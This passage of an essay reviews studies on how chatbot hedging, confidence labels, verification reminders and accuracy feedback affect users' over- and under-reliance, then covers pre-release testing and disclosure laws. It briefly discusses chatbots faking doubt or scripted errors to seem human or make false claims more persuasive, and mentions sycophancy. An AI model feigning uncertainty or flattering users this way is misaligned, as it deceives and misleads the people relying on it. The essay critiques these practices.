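A chatbot can show its fallibility honestly by saying when an answer may be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. It expressed no doubt to one group and hedged half of its answers to the other two, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") for one and impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") for the other.

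First-person hedging significantly raised people's accuracy, from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedging raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. People without the search engine did best, at 74%, because the search engine was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated the engine's right answers from its wrong ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so the results can be converted directly into figures for overreliance and underreliance.

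| Answers shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No hedging in the group | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, not hedged | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, not hedged | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Within each hedging group, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the engine hedged, but they also rejected more right ones. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had placed the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right. First-person hedging may also have made people more cautious overall, since that group accepted fewer wrong answers even when the engine expressed no doubt.

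Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. The user in the earlier example judged 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and made 9.5 bad decisions. Suppose a hedge halves the odds that she accepts an answer. If the chatbot hedges half of its answers at random, she accepts 4.2 wrong answers and rejects 6.5 right ones, so her bad decisions rise to 10.7. If it hedges eight of the 10 wrong answers and only nine of the 90 right ones, her bad decisions fall to 8.6. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that language models were often overconfident and that the doubts they expressed were a poor guide to their accuracy.

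Admitting doubt may also drive users away. When the search engine hedged in the first person, people's stated desire to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedging caused no such drop, so a company has a commercial reason to choose the version that seems to work less well. Perhaps a friendly manner would make frequent hedging easier to tolerate, but the experiment did not test this.

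A company could fake doubt as easily as it could fake a typo, and a machine that says "I'm not sure" at random is no more honest than one that makes scripted typos. One participant suspected that the engine hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". The hedges did not make it seem more human, but the researchers warn that someone could use expressions of uncertainty to make false claims more persuasive.

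Confidence labels have similar problems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, those told it was high rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, while those told it was low rated it at 3.62. Right answers were also rated at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

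Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Participants gave ratings rather than making decisions, so the experiment can't show how labels affect overreliance or underreliance. When Warren and colleagues interviewed people before the experiment, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer ("So I wouldn't need to do that"), so a label meant to encourage checking would make that person less likely to check.

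### Warnings and track records

A reminder to check advice may work better than more elaborate measures. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. For some people, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. For others, it highlighted the words that the model had generated with less certainty, or argued for an answer without stating it. The table counts only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. A higher ratio of odds means that people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

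| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 3.1 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.8 |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | 2.4 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, though not significantly. If the estimates are right, highlighting could do more harm than good with an accurate chatbot. Suppose a chatbot contradicts a user's first answer 100 times and is right 90 times. Highlighting would keep the user from accepting about two wrong answers but make them reject about 13 more right ones.

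Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice (p = .04). With this many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance. No measure significantly improved the balance in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. The researchers expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as people learn to ignore it.

A plain notice that errors are possible seems to do even less. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A warning attached to every answer gives people no reason to doubt any particular one. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail were more promising. They helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A note that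 a chatbot often confuses the most famous case with the first might have prompted the quiz writer to look up the elephants. Citing sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because it makes checking easier, while explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Users seem to share this preference for specific guidance. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people marked which parts of various notices they found helpful or unhelpful. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. But these preferences may not predict what people do.

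Showing people how accurate a chatbot has been can also help, as long as they learn the right answers. Jones and colleagues found that people who received this feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the wrong assistant at least as often as the right one. The 61% mentioned earlier, who followed a consistently wrong assistant despite feedback, were unsure of their own answers. Feedback seems to reduce both overreliance on a bad assistant and underreliance on a good one, but few users receive it because they ask chatbots questions they can't answer themselves.

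A good record can also mislead people. When an assistant that had been right four times in a row argued for a false answer, it persuaded people more often than chance would predict. A published accuracy figure could mislead them too. A score on a technical test may also mean little to someone writing a quiz.

None of these experiments varied how likeable the machine was. A reminder to verify might work just as well in a cheerful voice, or people might treat it as mere politeness.

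### What could developers measure before release?

A developer could test whether a new personality makes people rely on a model too much by adapting the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The developer would have to test each version's own answers, because training for warmth can change accuracy as well as tone. It could then report, for each personality, how much people liked the model, what share of its wrong answers they accepted, what share of its right answers they rejected and how often they checked. Planting errors in ordinary users' conversations would be irresponsible, so the developer would need to recruit volunteers and tell them the right answers afterwards.

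Lujain Ibrahim, who led the main experiment on warmth fine-tuning, also proposed tests of reliance with Collins and colleagues in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). They propose comparing how often people rely on a model with how often it is right, by planting errors and recording whether people check its answers. They argue that many conversations still lack valid methods for measuring reliance. Someone may adopt half of a paragraph, accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or change her mind gradually over several messages, and career advice often has no right answer. For such cases they suggest measuring how much of a model's text people keep, or asking people days or weeks later whether they achieved what they wanted.

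For factual questions, a single score could reflect both a model's overconfidence and its users' reliance on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies the rate at which a model is overconfident by the rate at which people rely on its confident answers. This "overreliance risk" averaged nearly 10% for GPT-4o and was about 40% for a small Llama model. If warmth makes a model less accurate and its users less critical, a score like this could reflect both effects, as long as the developer measured reliance separately for each personality. But it would not measure underreliance, so a model that people ignored completely would get a perfect score of zero.

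No developer or outside evaluator seems to have published a pre-release test of how a model's personality affects whether real users accept its wrong answers. They have the expertise to do so. Kim and colleagues did most of their work on hedging at Microsoft, and they recommend testing such language with users before release. Several of Warren's colleagues worked at Meta, and Ibrahim's include staff of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. But these were research projects, not conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI promised related tests for sycophancy after its failed update, but testing whether a model agrees with false beliefs doesn't show how many of its errors people accept.

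### Would the law prevent a staged typo?

Existing rules mainly concern whether people know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty applies from August 2026. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban covers only those that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

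In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable under that law. Since January 2026, another California law has required operators of companion chatbots to state clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. New York has required operators of AI companions to give such notices since November 2025, and to repeat them at least every three hours in long conversations.

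A chatbot that admits to being a machine but fakes small errors would still satisfy these disclosure rules. The European ban on deceptive techniques could apply, but a regulator would have to show that the errors impaired people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm. No experiment has shown this. General consumer law might apply if a company used scripted corrections to suggest that its chatbot checked its answers, particularly if this helped sell something.

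Companies may find it harder to escape responsibility for their chatbots' false answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about misleading information from an airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. Such rulings give companies a reason to prevent wrong answers, but not harmless typos.
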